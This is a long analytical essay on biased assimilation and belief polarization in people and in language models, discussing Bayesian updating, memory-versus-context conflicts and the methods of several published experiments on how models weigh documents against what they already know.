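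To test this, they gave students pairs of short arguments on seven issues. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be sentenced to death. In the first experiment, 54 students read the arguments on a computer that timed their reading. The students rated how strong the arguments were, then listed what had come to mind as they considered each conclusion. Across two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, thought of more refutations of them and judged them weaker. The size and form of the effect depended on whether people held the belief with emotional conviction.

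Stored material may also explain why ChatGPT accepted an answer from its memory that came with no supporting evidence. In people, Edwards and Smith could distinguish the effect of stored material from that of extra scrutiny by measuring how long participants spent on an argument and what thoughts they reported.

### Did people really move apart?

Lord and colleagues asked students how much their opinions had changed. A more direct method is to measure people's opinions before and after they read the evidence and take the difference. The two methods can give different results, because a person who has just spent several minutes arguing against a study may feel that their opinion has grown stronger when it hasn't.

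In four studies of this question, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation of essays on two controversial issues, and it was associated with the attitude changes that people reported. On capital punishment, people also reported that their attitudes had polarized. But according to Guess and Coppock, who list five replications published between 1985 and 2012, no replication found polarization when it measured change directly.

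Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, add that some apparent polarization is just people who started out neutral forming a moderate opinion. They reserve the term for people who move from a moderate opinion to an extreme one, and found that this does happen after mixed evidence, but not often.

Guess and Coppock's replication of the 1979 study used people recruited online in 2014. Of the participants who read one study on each side, 50 supported capital punishment and 68 opposed it. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence as 3.2 points better done than the other study, and opponents rated it as 2.8 points worse. The gaps in 1979 were 3.1 and 1.8 points. Self-reported polarization appeared again and was larger than in the original.

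Guess and Coppock nevertheless reject the original conclusion, because the 1979 study had no control condition. Everyone read the same mixed evidence, so the researchers couldn't compare the students with similar ones who had read something else. They therefore also randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence they received, on every measure of change the researchers used.

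This also counts against the backfire effect, in which evidence against a belief makes people hold it more firmly. If the evidence had backfired, opponents who read more evidence for deterrence would have ended up believing in it less than opponents who read less. In the book *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) argues for the opposite pattern, in which people who disagree shift their views in the same direction when given the same information.

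Some later studies reported that people with strong opinions moved apart. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two, one on eight issues, including marijuana legalization and tuition increases, and one on the assassination of John F. Kennedy. In both, people with weak opinions did not diverge. So polarization may occur among people with strong opinions without being the usual response to mixed evidence.

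The unequal ratings have held up much better than the polarization. But they don't show that people refuse to learn from unwelcome evidence, since someone can rate a study as poor and still change their mind because of it, as Guess and Coppock note.

### Judging a source by what it says

If a kitchen thermometer read 60 °C in a pan of boiling water, most people would rightly decide that the thermometer was broken. They would be using a belief about the world to judge the quality of evidence against that belief.

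*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) found that scientists also judge research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agree with their beliefs. This held both in an experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and in a survey of practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Jern and colleagues cite Koehler among the work behind a general consensus that judging evidence this way can be rational. A result that contradicts much earlier evidence is more likely than an expected result to come from a mistake, so readers have reason to doubt it even before they find a mistake.

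Lord and colleagues accepted this point in 1979, and gave reports of herbal cures for cancer as an example of something people are right to doubt. They objected to people then using the evidence they had marked down to become more confident in the belief that made them mark it down. In the thermometer case, knowing how water boils is a good reason to discard the reading. But a discarded reading gives the cook no new evidence about how water boils, so the cook shouldn't be any surer than before. The argument from plausibility can therefore justify the unequal ratings, but it doesn't by itself justify more extreme beliefs.

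### How mixed evidence can rationally push people apart

Jern and colleagues use Bayesian reasoning, which revises beliefs by the rules of probability, to argue that even this next step can sometimes be rational. Evidence supports a claim if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Two people who agree on those likelihoods must revise their beliefs in the same direction, even if they start far apart. But people can revise them in opposite directions if the meaning of the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about.

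For the death penalty study, that could be the general expert opinion. Suppose researchers tend to find what they expect, and the probability that a study finds deterrence is as follows.

| | Experts believe in deterrence | Experts don't |
|---|---|---|
| The death penalty deters murder | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| It doesn't | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Studies usually agree with each other when the experts are right. If the experts are wrong, each study is equally likely to find deterrence or not, because the facts favor one result and the researchers' expectations favor the other. One study on each side is therefore a sign that the experts are wrong. The probability that one study finds deterrence and the next finds none is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the experts are wrong, but only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if they are right.

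Alice gives deterrence a probability of 0.80 and thinks it 80% likely that the experts disagree with her. Reading one study on each side makes her more suspicious of the experts, which by the rules of probability raises her confidence in deterrence to about 0.88. Bob starts at 0.20 and thinks that the experts believe in deterrence, so the same two studies lower his confidence to about 0.12. Their views move further apart even though both reason correctly from their starting beliefs.

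Jern and colleagues say only that the 1979 results can't rule out their explanation, not that the Stanford students thought like this. The explanation needs assumptions that Lord and colleagues never measured, such as each side believing that the experts are against it.

They also tested whether ordinary people respond to background beliefs in this way, using invented diseases so that feelings wouldn't affect their judgments. A chart showed 417 participants how common each of four diseases was among patients with certain symptoms. The diseases fell into two classes, and participants had to judge which class a patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two conflicting test results. In one condition, the first result pointed to a very common disease in the class participants already favoured, and the second pointed to a rare disease in the other class. Participants could reasonably dismiss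 the second result as an error and become more certain of the class they favoured.

People became more certain more often in this condition than in a control condition, where the results should have left their confidence unchanged. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in the control condition. Without that question, people most often became less certain. The experiment shows that some people take background beliefs into account when they read mixed evidence, but it doesn't show that most do.

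Dorst raises a more basic objection in *Rational Polarization*. On standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's confidence today must equal the average confidence they expect to have after seeing the evidence. If Alice could tell in advance that reading the studies would make her surer, she would already have reason to be surer. Before reading anything, she should expect a 30% chance of two studies in favour, which would take her confidence to 0.96, a 30% chance of two against, which would take it to 0.54, and a 40% chance of one of each, which would take it to 0.88 (all three chances are approximate). Weighted by those chances, the average is about 0.80, which matches her confidence before reading.

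Different background beliefs can explain why Alice becomes more confident after a particular mixed pair, but they can't justify drifting further towards your own side when you could have predicted that you would. Dorst thinks predictable polarization can be rational, but only if we give up some of the standard assumptions.

The explanation also fails if Alice knows that someone deliberately showed her one study on each side. She then learns nothing from the conflict about whether the experts are right, so her confidence should stay at 0.80. This matters for experiments on models too, because the researchers choose one document for each side.

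### Signs of biased assimilation

One sign of bias is that people rate equally good evidence differently depending on whether it agrees with their beliefs. The cleanest test keeps the method the same and changes only the result. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading the report. People whose prediction came true rated the study's method more highly than people whose prediction failed. Prior knowledge can justify some difference of this kind, so unequal ratings are only weak evidence of irrationality, though they are stronger evidence when the reader had little reason for the original belief.

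Another sign is unequal scrutiny, which researchers can measure in people by timing their reading and counting the objections they raise against each side. It makes sense to check surprising claims more carefully, but a fair reader who counts a flaw against an unwelcome study should count the same flaw against a welcome one.

The most telling sign of bias is that people move towards their prior belief after seeing balanced evidence. Balance is hard to ensure, though it is easier with chance events than with essays about crime. Nickerson describes an experiment by Peterson and DuCharme in which people saw 60 coloured chips and judged which of two urns they came from. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other by exactly the same amount, so the evidence cancelled out. People still tended to choose the urn that the first 30 draws had favoured, apparently because they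 had formed an opinion halfway through and kept to it.

Outside such experiments, a reader's background beliefs may explain the shift in belief, as they do for Alice. Giving similar readers different mixes of evidence helps to tell whether they do. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes more confident that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No set of background beliefs can make that rational, because if some possible results count for a claim, at least one other must count against it.

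To detect a change in confidence, researchers have to measure it before and after the reader sees the evidence, because a reader who keeps the same answer may not have become more or less confident.

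## When relying on prior knowledge is not a bias

A model might read one document that credits Rowe with the Corvane lighthouse and another that credits Pell. If it still answers "Rowe", it may not be biased. To judge whether it is, we need to know how confident an unbiased reader would be after reading the same documents. We can calculate that confidence using Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising beliefs.

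### Adding up the evidence

When there are two rival answers, the reader multiplies the starting odds by a likelihood ratio for each document. For the Rowe document, this is the probability that someone would write it if Rowe were the designer, divided by the probability that they would write it if Pell were. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tests models with the logarithm of this rule, which turns the multiplication into addition:

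posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + weight of document 1 + weight of document 2

The prior is the probability a reader gives an answer before reading the documents, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. A document's weight is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The weight is positive if the document supports the memory answer and negative if it supports the rival. The weights can be added only if the documents are independent, meaning that once you know who the designer was, reading one document doesn't help you predict the contents of the other.

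A reader with a prior of 0.8 for Rowe starts with odds of 4 to 1. If each document is nine times as likely to appear when it names the right person as when it names the wrong one, its weight is 2.20 for or against Rowe.

| What the reader has read | Log-odds of "Rowe" | Probability of "Rowe" |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| The Rowe document | 3.58 | 0.97 |
| The Pell document | −0.81 | 0.31 |
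| Both documents | 1.39 | 0.80 |

The two weights cancel, so the reader's beliefs don't change. If it must give one name and picks the more probable one, it answers "Rowe" every time. Over a hundred such questions, its memorization ratio would be 100%, even though it gave both documents the same weight. An even split is the right benchmark only for a reader that has no prior or has to ignore it.

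Biased assimilation also requires that the weight a reader gives a document depend on the reader's prior. Imagine a second reader that gives the Rowe document its full 2.20 but counts the Pell document at half strength because it disagrees. This reader finishes at 0.92 and also answers "Rowe", so an experiment that records only the answer can't tell the two readers apart. Even if the experiment measured the rise to 0.92, the Pell document might simply have been worse. To find out, researchers can give the same documents to a reader whose prior favours the other side, as in the death penalty study.

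Real passages are rarely equally strong. An unbiased reader with a prior of 0.8 should abandon its remembered answer whenever the opposing passage is stronger by more than 1.39 in log-odds. If neither side has better passages on average, the reader's memorization ratio will be between 50% and 100%, depending on how much the passages vary in strength. GPT-4's ratio on PopQA is in that range. ChatGPT's is below it, which suggests that the passages opposing its memory were stronger or that it gave its memory too little weight.

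In a pilot with 1,000 cases, Xie and colleagues found models equally receptive to opposing passages written by ChatGPT and by GPT-4, so having ChatGPT write the passages opposing GPT-4 probably made little difference to their strength. But they also found that ChatGPT tended to favor the longer passage.

### Measuring the change in belief

Two documents given equal weight can change a reader's confidence by different amounts. In the table, the Rowe document raises the reader's confidence by 17 percentage points and the Pell document lowers it by 49, because a belief already at 0.8 has little room to rise. Anyone who compared only these changes would wrongly conclude that the reader was overreacting to opposing evidence.

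*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tested how models changed their estimates of patients' risk of needing ventilation as new evidence came in. Evidence that a patient was getting worse moved the estimates more than matched evidence of improvement. The room left on the scale for estimates to rise or fall helped explain this difference when the evidence was weak, but not when it was moderate or strong. With strong evidence, the proportional change was larger for worsening in about 67% of comparisons and for improvement in about 27%.

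The models gave too much weight to bad news whether they had started with a low or a high estimate of the risk. Bad news contradicts a low estimate and agrees with a high one, so the models were not favouring what they already thought. If the researchers had tested only patients whom the models considered high-risk, the result would have looked like confirmation bias.

Log-odds correct for the limited room that probabilities near 0 or 1 have to move, but they don't help if a model's probabilities are inconsistent with each other. *From Prompts to Posteriors*, a 2026 paper on Bayesian inference in prompts, treats coherence as a precondition for comparing a model with an ideal reader. It tests for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that seem fair by the model's own probabilities but are certain to lose money.

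Another measure is the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* It correlates the change in a model's log-odds with the change that the model's own likelihoods imply. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends it to models' beliefs about their opponents in games. But a high correlation doesn't rule out errors of scale, since a model that gave every document half its proper weight would still get a perfect score.

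### When a claim lowers trust in its source

An unbiased reader's prior can rightly affect how much it trusts a source, as with the kitchen thermometer. Suppose careful sources always name the right designer, careless ones pick one of the two names at random, and the reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a source is careful. The source then names the right person with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1, which gives the likelihood ratio of nine used above.

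The reader should lower its trust in the Pell source from 0.80 to 0.62 after reading its document, because careless sources are more likely to name someone who probably didn't design the lighthouse. It should raise its trust in the Rowe source to 0.86 after reading that document. Suppose each source then names the builder of the harbour wall, about whom the reader has no prior view. The reader should give the Rowe source's claim a likelihood ratio of about 14 and the Pell source's claim a ratio of only about 4. This difference would look like favouritism to someone who doesn't know the reasoning behind it.

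The effect is much stronger for nearly impossible claims. A reader that is 99.9% sure that snow isn't black should have less than 1% trust in the source of a passage arguing that it is, and should therefore give little weight to the rest of the passage.

However, the reader can't use this loss of trust to discount the same claim again. The formula starts from the prior, so it already accounts for how improbable Pell was. Suppose the reader revises its trust in both sources, reweighs their claims about the lighthouse using the new figures, and then adds its prior as usual. It will end at about 0.93 even though the evidence was perfectly balanced. The reader had good reasons to trust one source more than the other, but it has counted its prior twice.

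### Evidence the reader already has

A reader can also double-count the supporting document. In the 2023 experiment, the model had written the supporting passages from memory. If such a passage only repeats what produced the prior of 0.8, it is not new evidence and should get zero weight. The reader should then finish at 0.31, as if it had read only the Pell document.

The prompt didn't tell the models where the passages came from, though, and a reader that believes a passage came from an outside source has reason to treat it as evidence. The same problem can arise when an assistant searches the web. If a model learned about the lighthouse from a web page and a search later returns that page, the model has no new reason to believe the page's claims, but it may have no way to detect that the source is the same.

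How much weight to give a report that partly repeats another depends on how much their errors overlap. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built artificial cases where the correct weight can be calculated exactly. Two sources each gave three reports about a hidden fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three if their errors are independent, about 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and one if the reports are copies.

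Telling a model to count each source only once is therefore not a safe remedy. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed that instruction in all 744 cases, and doing so moved both models' estimates further from the correct probability.

### The instruction decides whether memory should count

Someone who asks "Who designed the lighthouse?" wants to know what is true, so the model should use everything it knows. If its prior for Rowe is 0.8 and two documents disagree with equal weight, "Rowe, probably" is a good answer. If the person asks for an answer based only on the documents, the model should leave out the prior. The log-odds are then the sum of the two document weights, which is zero, so the model should reply that the documents disagree.

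A model that answers "Rowe" to the second request has made a mistake, but the mistake may not be what psychologists call biased assimilation. The model may have given the two documents equal weight and also relied on its memory when it shouldn't have. The 2023 prompt was closer to the second request, because it mentioned only the given information. If the prompt is read that way, GPT-4 relied too much on its memory on PopQA, but its ratio doesn't show that it gave the opposing passages too little weight.

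Sun and colleagues designed *Task Matters* to separate these cases by keeping the fact the same and changing the task. In one example, the model's answer from memory is that boulders thrown out by an impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. One contradicting passage gives a plausible cause, the pull of Mars's gravity, and another gives an implausible one, an alien dance party. Depending on the task, the model has to copy the relevant sentence from the passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone, or report both views.

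Contradiction lowered performance in every task that called for knowledge, but made little difference when the model only had to copy a sentence. All six models did worse when they had to answer from a passage that contradicted what they knew, and when they had to answer from memory with a contradicting passage present. GPT-5.2 did much worse in both cases. Making the instructions stronger or weaker changed the overall scores but not this pattern. So the models mixed memory and text even when the task called for only one of them. A study that only told models to answer from the passage, or only from memory, would have measured just one of these two effects.

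The researchers also counted which answer the models left out when they had a passage supporting each side and should have reported both. When the contradictions were plausible, an average of 37.4% of errors across the six models gave only the answer the model already believed, 23.1% gave only the opposing answer, and the rest gave neither. GPT-5.2's overall score doesn't distinguish between these errors.

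When the models gave only one answer, they therefore favoured their own by roughly three to two. An unbiased reader with a prior would do the same if it had to choose, although here the task was to report both answers. The preference was also easy to reverse. When the researchers lengthened the opposing passage by repeating it, 48.1% of the errors gave only the opposing answer and 14.6% gave only the model's own.

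Relying on prior knowledge at the wrong time can cause practical problems. Many researchers use models to mark other models' answers against a reference answer, and the marker should set aside its own knowledge of the subject. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist, and the reference answer was "Yes". The answer under review agreed, but repeated advice from its source document about sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to check whether the answers matched. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human markers was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between the humans.

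### A symmetry test on the 2023 results

Researchers can look for unequal document weights without knowing a model's prior. They can start with one passage supporting a claim and one contradicting it, then add another to either side. If the model gives passages on both sides equal weight, an extra supporting passage should raise the log-odds of the claim as much as an extra contradicting one lowers them. The prior affects the starting log-odds but not the size of either change.

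Xie and colleagues did not run this test, but they published the ratios needed for it. On PopQA, GPT-4's ratio was 65.4% with one passage on each side, 91.0% with an extra supporting passage and 50.3% with an extra contradicting one. From these ratios, I calculated a rise of 1.68 in log-odds with the extra supporting passage and a fall of 0.62 with the extra contradicting one. The table gives my calculations for all eight models.

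| Model | PopQA: rise with a supporting passage | PopQA: fall with a contradicting passage | StrategyQA: rise with a supporting passage | StrategyQA: fall with a contradicting passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.11 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 1.68 | 0.62 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.57 | 1.95 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-7B | 1.32 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Llama2-7B | 1.30 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
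| Llama2-70B | 0.65 | 1.63 | 1.12 | 0.37 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.24 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Vicuna-33B | 1.90 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

On PopQA, six of the eight models moved further in response to the supporting passage than to the opposing one, and ChatGPT moved almost four times as far. PaLM 2 and Llama2-70B showed the reverse. The pattern in the six models looks more like biased assimilation than any result from the comparison with one passage on each side.

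The StrategyQA results weaken that interpretation. On those questions, ChatGPT and GPT-4 responded to the two kinds of passage almost equally, and PaLM 2, Llama2-70B and Llama2-7B all reversed their preference. A general habit of discounting contrary evidence shouldn't disappear or reverse when the questions change. However, the StrategyQA ratios leave out many uncertain replies, which made up between a quarter and a third of ChatGPT's answers in these arrangements.

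The ratios also pool thousands of questions, and pooling can produce an imbalance by itself. For every 100 PopQA questions on which ChatGPT sees one passage on each side, it gives the memory answer to 43 and the counter-answer to 57. Adding a second supporting passage raises the number of memory answers to about 86, overturning 43 counter-answers. Adding a second contradicting passage instead lowers it to 30, overturning 13 memory answers.

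A model that gave every passage the same weight would produce these numbers if 43 of its counter-answers but only 13 of its memory answers had been narrow decisions. This is quite possible if the model remembers some facts very firmly and is unsure of the rest. To rule it out, a researcher would need the change in log-odds for each question.

Some of the extra passages came from Wikipedia and others were written by ChatGPT, which may also matter. If the Wikipedia text, which always supported the true answer, was more persuasive, models with many wrong answers from memory should have shifted more in response to the contradicting passage. PaLM 2, which answered only about a third of the questions correctly from memory, fits this. Vicuna-33B answered even fewer correctly but hardly shifted, so the source of the text can't explain the whole pattern.

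If the weights in the table were stable, they would predict the model's ratios when it gets an extra passage on each side. For Qwen-7B, Llama2-7B and Vicuna-7B, the predicted PopQA ratios are within about three percentage points of the published ones. For Llama2-70B, the predicted ratio is 35% and the published ratio is 62.9%. For PaLM 2, they are 25% and 53.9%.

The two reversals on PopQA are therefore unreliable. PaLM 2's may come from a misprint, because the published table gives the same ratio, 15.8%, for two different arrangements. ChatGPT's large imbalance is also doubtful, since its weights predict 78% and the published ratio is 63.3%. The only remaining evidence is a moderate lean towards supporting passages in three small models, which pooling could still explain.

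### Can the starting belief predict the change?

A different test looks for the pattern that bias should leave across many questions. It relies on the rule Dorst used, that an ideal reader can't predict which way its own confidence will move. This is called the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes it as necessary for Bayesian learning when the order of the data doesn't matter, and cites earlier experiments with artificial data in which language models violated it.

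He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a number:

change in belief = score × starting belief + constant + error

A score of zero means knowing the starting belief doesn't help predict the change. A positive score means beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low. The fair reader in the lighthouse example scores zero because its belief stays where it started, whether at 0.8 or 0.2. The reader that halves unwelcome documents goes from 0.8 to 0.92 and from 0.2 to 0.08, which gives a score of 0.41, so the test distinguishes it from the fair reader even though both choose the same answers.

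The researchers applied it to six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models worked through forecasting questions, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. Some reasoned alone step by step, and others debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o read each stage of the reasoning and estimated how strongly the model believed the claim.

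When the models reasoned alone, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had positive scores. The average score per reasoning step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. At 0.103, each step moves a belief that starts at 0.9 about eight percentage points further upward than one that starts at 0.1. Asking the models to think critically made little difference to the overall average. The pattern was less consistent in debates, where 12 of the 18 scores on forecasting questions were negative, although none was reliably different from zero.

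Some of this could reflect cautious opening estimates rather than bias. Suppose a model starts with 0.6 confidence in its initial answers to a set of questions, about 80% of those answers are right, and it then works out the correct answer to each question by reasoning. Its average confidence in the initial answers rises from 0.6 to about 0.8. This rise is predictable, but the reasoning was sound and only the opening estimate was too low. He et al. partly address this possibility by showing that higher scores went with less accurate forecasts. If the scores reflected only caution followed by good reasoning, higher scores should have gone with more accurate forecasts.

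Mistakes in GPT-4o's ratings are a less likely explanation. Two human judges' ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. Random errors in the first rating would also tend to lower the score, because a belief that GPT-4o rated too high at the start would seem to fall afterwards.

The larger limitation for the question about documents is that these models were changing their views in response to their own reasoning. He and colleagues say they did not study how models engage with external evidence, and suggest it for future work. Their results are good evidence that a model's reasoning can strengthen a view it already holds, but they don't show that the model would give less weight to a document that contradicts that view.

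### How confidence responds to documents

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) did give the models outside evidence. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o on science questions, trivia and school mathematics, and asked for the models' confidence. By their standard, supporting evidence should raise confidence, opposing evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should not change it.

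| Evidence given to GPT-4o on science questions | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73% |
| Supporting the correct answer | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| Supporting text plus contradictions | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| Contradictions only | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant text | 0.861 | 70% |

Mixed evidence had nearly the same effect as purely supporting evidence, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored the contradictory sentences. The mixture contained all of the original supporting sentences and only half as many contradictory ones, so an unbiased reader should also have become more confident. The supporting sentences also favored the true answer, which may or may not have been the model's answer from memory.

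Stated confidence fell slightly more after irrelevant text than after contradictions, so a researcher can't treat every fall after a contradicting document as a response to its claims. A fair experiment needs a condition with an irrelevant document of similar length. The figures measure confidence in whichever answer the model gave, so they also can't show how far the model moved between two fixed answers.

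*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) comes closer to that by measuring the change in log-odds from each model's own starting belief. After 16 pieces of evidence, Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off had moved furthest towards the truth, multiplying the odds of the true outcome by about 2.7. Claude Opus 5 had moved least, multiplying them by about 1.4. A model should hardly move when it reads findings it already knows, so this small change does not by itself show that Opus 5 resists new evidence. Interpreting these figures requires a benchmark for how much of the evidence was new to each model.

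### The same answer with different evidence behind it

Two readers can give the same answer with the same probability and still have good reason to respond differently to new evidence. For example, two readers might start with no idea how uneven a coin is. If one sees one head in two tosses and the other sees 20 heads in 40, both should give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. If that toss comes up heads, the first reader should move to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

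In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the belief is worth. (This weight is a property of the belief, unlike the weight of a document.) They gave nine open models a set of coin tosses, either written out one by one or summarized as totals, then added 16 new tosses and measured how far the predictions moved. An ideal reader would count 64 old tosses as worth 64 new ones, whether the old tosses were listed or summarized.

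The models didn't. They treated 64 tosses as worth between 20 and 53 observations when the tosses were written out and between 9 and 151 when they were summarized, depending on the model. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion. The results also depended on how the question was worded. When the prompt only reported a probability from a source, one wording led the models to hold their belief as firmly as if it rested on 54 observations. With another wording that should have had the same answer, no evidence changed their belief.

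These results complicate any comparison between a memory and a document. A model may keep answering "Rowe" because it learned the fact from many sources, or because the question's wording makes its answers hard to change. A supporting passage and an opposing one may also influence the model differently because one states only a conclusion and the other gives details. None of this requires the model to treat evidence differently based on whether it agrees with what the model already knows.

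The models did better when they first worked out the number of heads and tails in writing. They then gave the 64 tosses as much weight as 58 to 67 tosses should have, in both forms. But they relied on the count they had written, even when it was wrong.

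## When the remembered answer merely appears in the text

A model that answers "Rowe" after reading one document for each designer may be relying on its prior, or it may simply be repeating the name because the Rowe document put it in the prompt. Language models tend to repeat names they have just read. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, while testing how well true documents correct a model's mistakes.

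### Correcting wrong answers with real documents

The researchers used six question sets in which every question comes with a document containing the answer. They first asked each model the questions without the documents, and kept only those where the model was wrong and the document contradicted its answer. For example, one answer from memory was that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, while the document gave the disease as cholera. They then asked again with the document. For four of the six sets, the prompt told the model to answer "by extracting information directly from the context", so a model that kept its answer from memory was making a mistake.

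The researchers tested two sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all of which are now old. These models rarely kept their wrong answers. Llama2-7B did so on 0.4–3.4% of questions, depending on the question set, Mixtral on 0.1–6.2% and GPT-3.5 on 0.1–12.0%. On average, the models gave the document's answer about 77–81% of the time. Most of the other replies were new answers that the scoring program marked wrong. But of 100 that the researchers checked by hand, 42 were wrong only in format and 23 were correct.

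The researchers noticed that when Llama2-7B kept its remembered answer, the document often contained that answer. For example, the model was asked who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show. The document said that Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests. The model had answered "Beyoncé" from memory, and it gave the same answer with the document in front of it.

Depending on the question set, the answer Llama2-7B gave from memory appeared in 32–88% of the documents that failed to change its answer, but in only 5–28% of all documents. On Natural Questions, the published figures imply that the model kept its answer about 9% of the time when the document contained it and less than 1% of the time when it didn't. The other models showed the same pattern on every question set, with the largest gap, 21 percentage points, for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA.

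Kortukov and colleagues found that a model keeps its remembered answer more often when that answer merely appears in the prompt. They called this effect parametric bias and suspected it was "a type of confirmation bias". But the correlation could also arise because such passages are easy to misread. If a passage names Beyoncé next to Coldplay, even a reader with no memory of the show might pick the wrong name.

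### Removing the answer and adding it

The researchers therefore changed the prompts in two ways. In one experiment, they removed the memory answer from documents that contained it by replacing its first token with a space. In the other, they left the document unchanged and added "Unrelated text:" and the memory answer after it. For example, one document listed the BBC stations that would carry a game, and the question asked which other station would broadcast it. After this document, they added "Unrelated text: talkSPORT".

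The table shows how often, in percent, each model kept its wrong answer. Each cell lists three figures in order: with the answer removed, with the original prompt, and with the answer added.

| Question set | Llama2-7B | Mixtral-8x7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.7 / 1.4 / 12.5 | 0.8 / 1.7 / 8.4 | 0.7 / 1.7 / 3.3 |
| SQuAD | 0.2 / 0.4 / 12.0 | 0.0 / 0.1 / 2.8 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.5 |
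| NewsQA | 0.5 / 0.8 / 7.6 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 4.5 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 1.1 |
| TriviaQA | 2.9 / 3.4 / 11.0 | 6.2 / 6.2 / 16.1 | 9.1 / 12.0 / 21.5 |
| SearchQA | 0.7 / 2.2 / 6.6 | 1.6 / 3.4 / 8.0 | 3.3 / 5.4 / 8.0 |
| HotpotQA | 0.5 / 1.3 / 7.3 | 0.6 / 1.2 / 4.3 | 0.7 / 1.3 / 2.4 |

Most documents never contained the remembered answer, so removing it made little difference in percentage points. On Natural Questions, though, the removal roughly halved the number of wrong answers that Llama2-7B and Mixtral kept. The share of correct answers mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, so a model that stopped repeating its old answer usually gave a different wrong one. Kortukov and colleagues suspect that the models sometimes read poorly. If so, removing the answer is a weak test of bias, because a model that picks the wrong name out of a passage for any reason will pick it less often once the name is gone.

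Adding the answer is a better test because the words after "Unrelated text" make no claim and cite no source, and the prompt labels them irrelevant. A reader who weighs evidence fairly should ignore them, but every model kept its wrong answer more often on every question set when they were added. The average rise was 7.9 percentage points for Llama2-7B, 5.2 for Mixtral, 4.8 for Llama2-70B and 2.6 for GPT-3.5.

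The models went wrong in different ways. On Natural Questions, Llama2-7B's share of correct answers fell by 9.5 points and its share of kept answers rose by 11.1, so the memory answer can account for the loss. GPT-3.5's correct answers fell by 8.9 points, but its kept answers rose by only 1.6. Most of its new mistakes were wrong answers other than the memory answer, so the extra line seems to have disrupted it for reasons largely unrelated to memory. Irrelevant text can have that effect. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work in which six models abandoned their trained answer in over 60% of cases after researchers added text, whether or not it was relevant.

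Kortukov and colleagues also didn't run a control in which the added line named something of the same kind as the remembered answer, such as another radio station. If models repeated that name just as often, the effect wouldn't depend on memory.

### A random word, a likely word and the runner-up

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, did compare different kinds of added word, using BERT, a Google model that fills in a missing word. They took questions that BERT-large answered correctly, such as "Munich is located in ___", and put one wrong word and a question mark in front of each. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell from 100% for two groups of facts.

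| Word placed before the question | Example | 7,034 facts from Wikidata | 386 birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | "Dinosaurs?" | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| Right answer to a similar question | "Somalia?" | 48.3 | 44.7 |
| An answer the model itself ranked highly | "Prussia?" | 59.9 | 99.5 |
| The same, then 20 neutral sentences | "Prussia?" | 41.2 | 98.4 |

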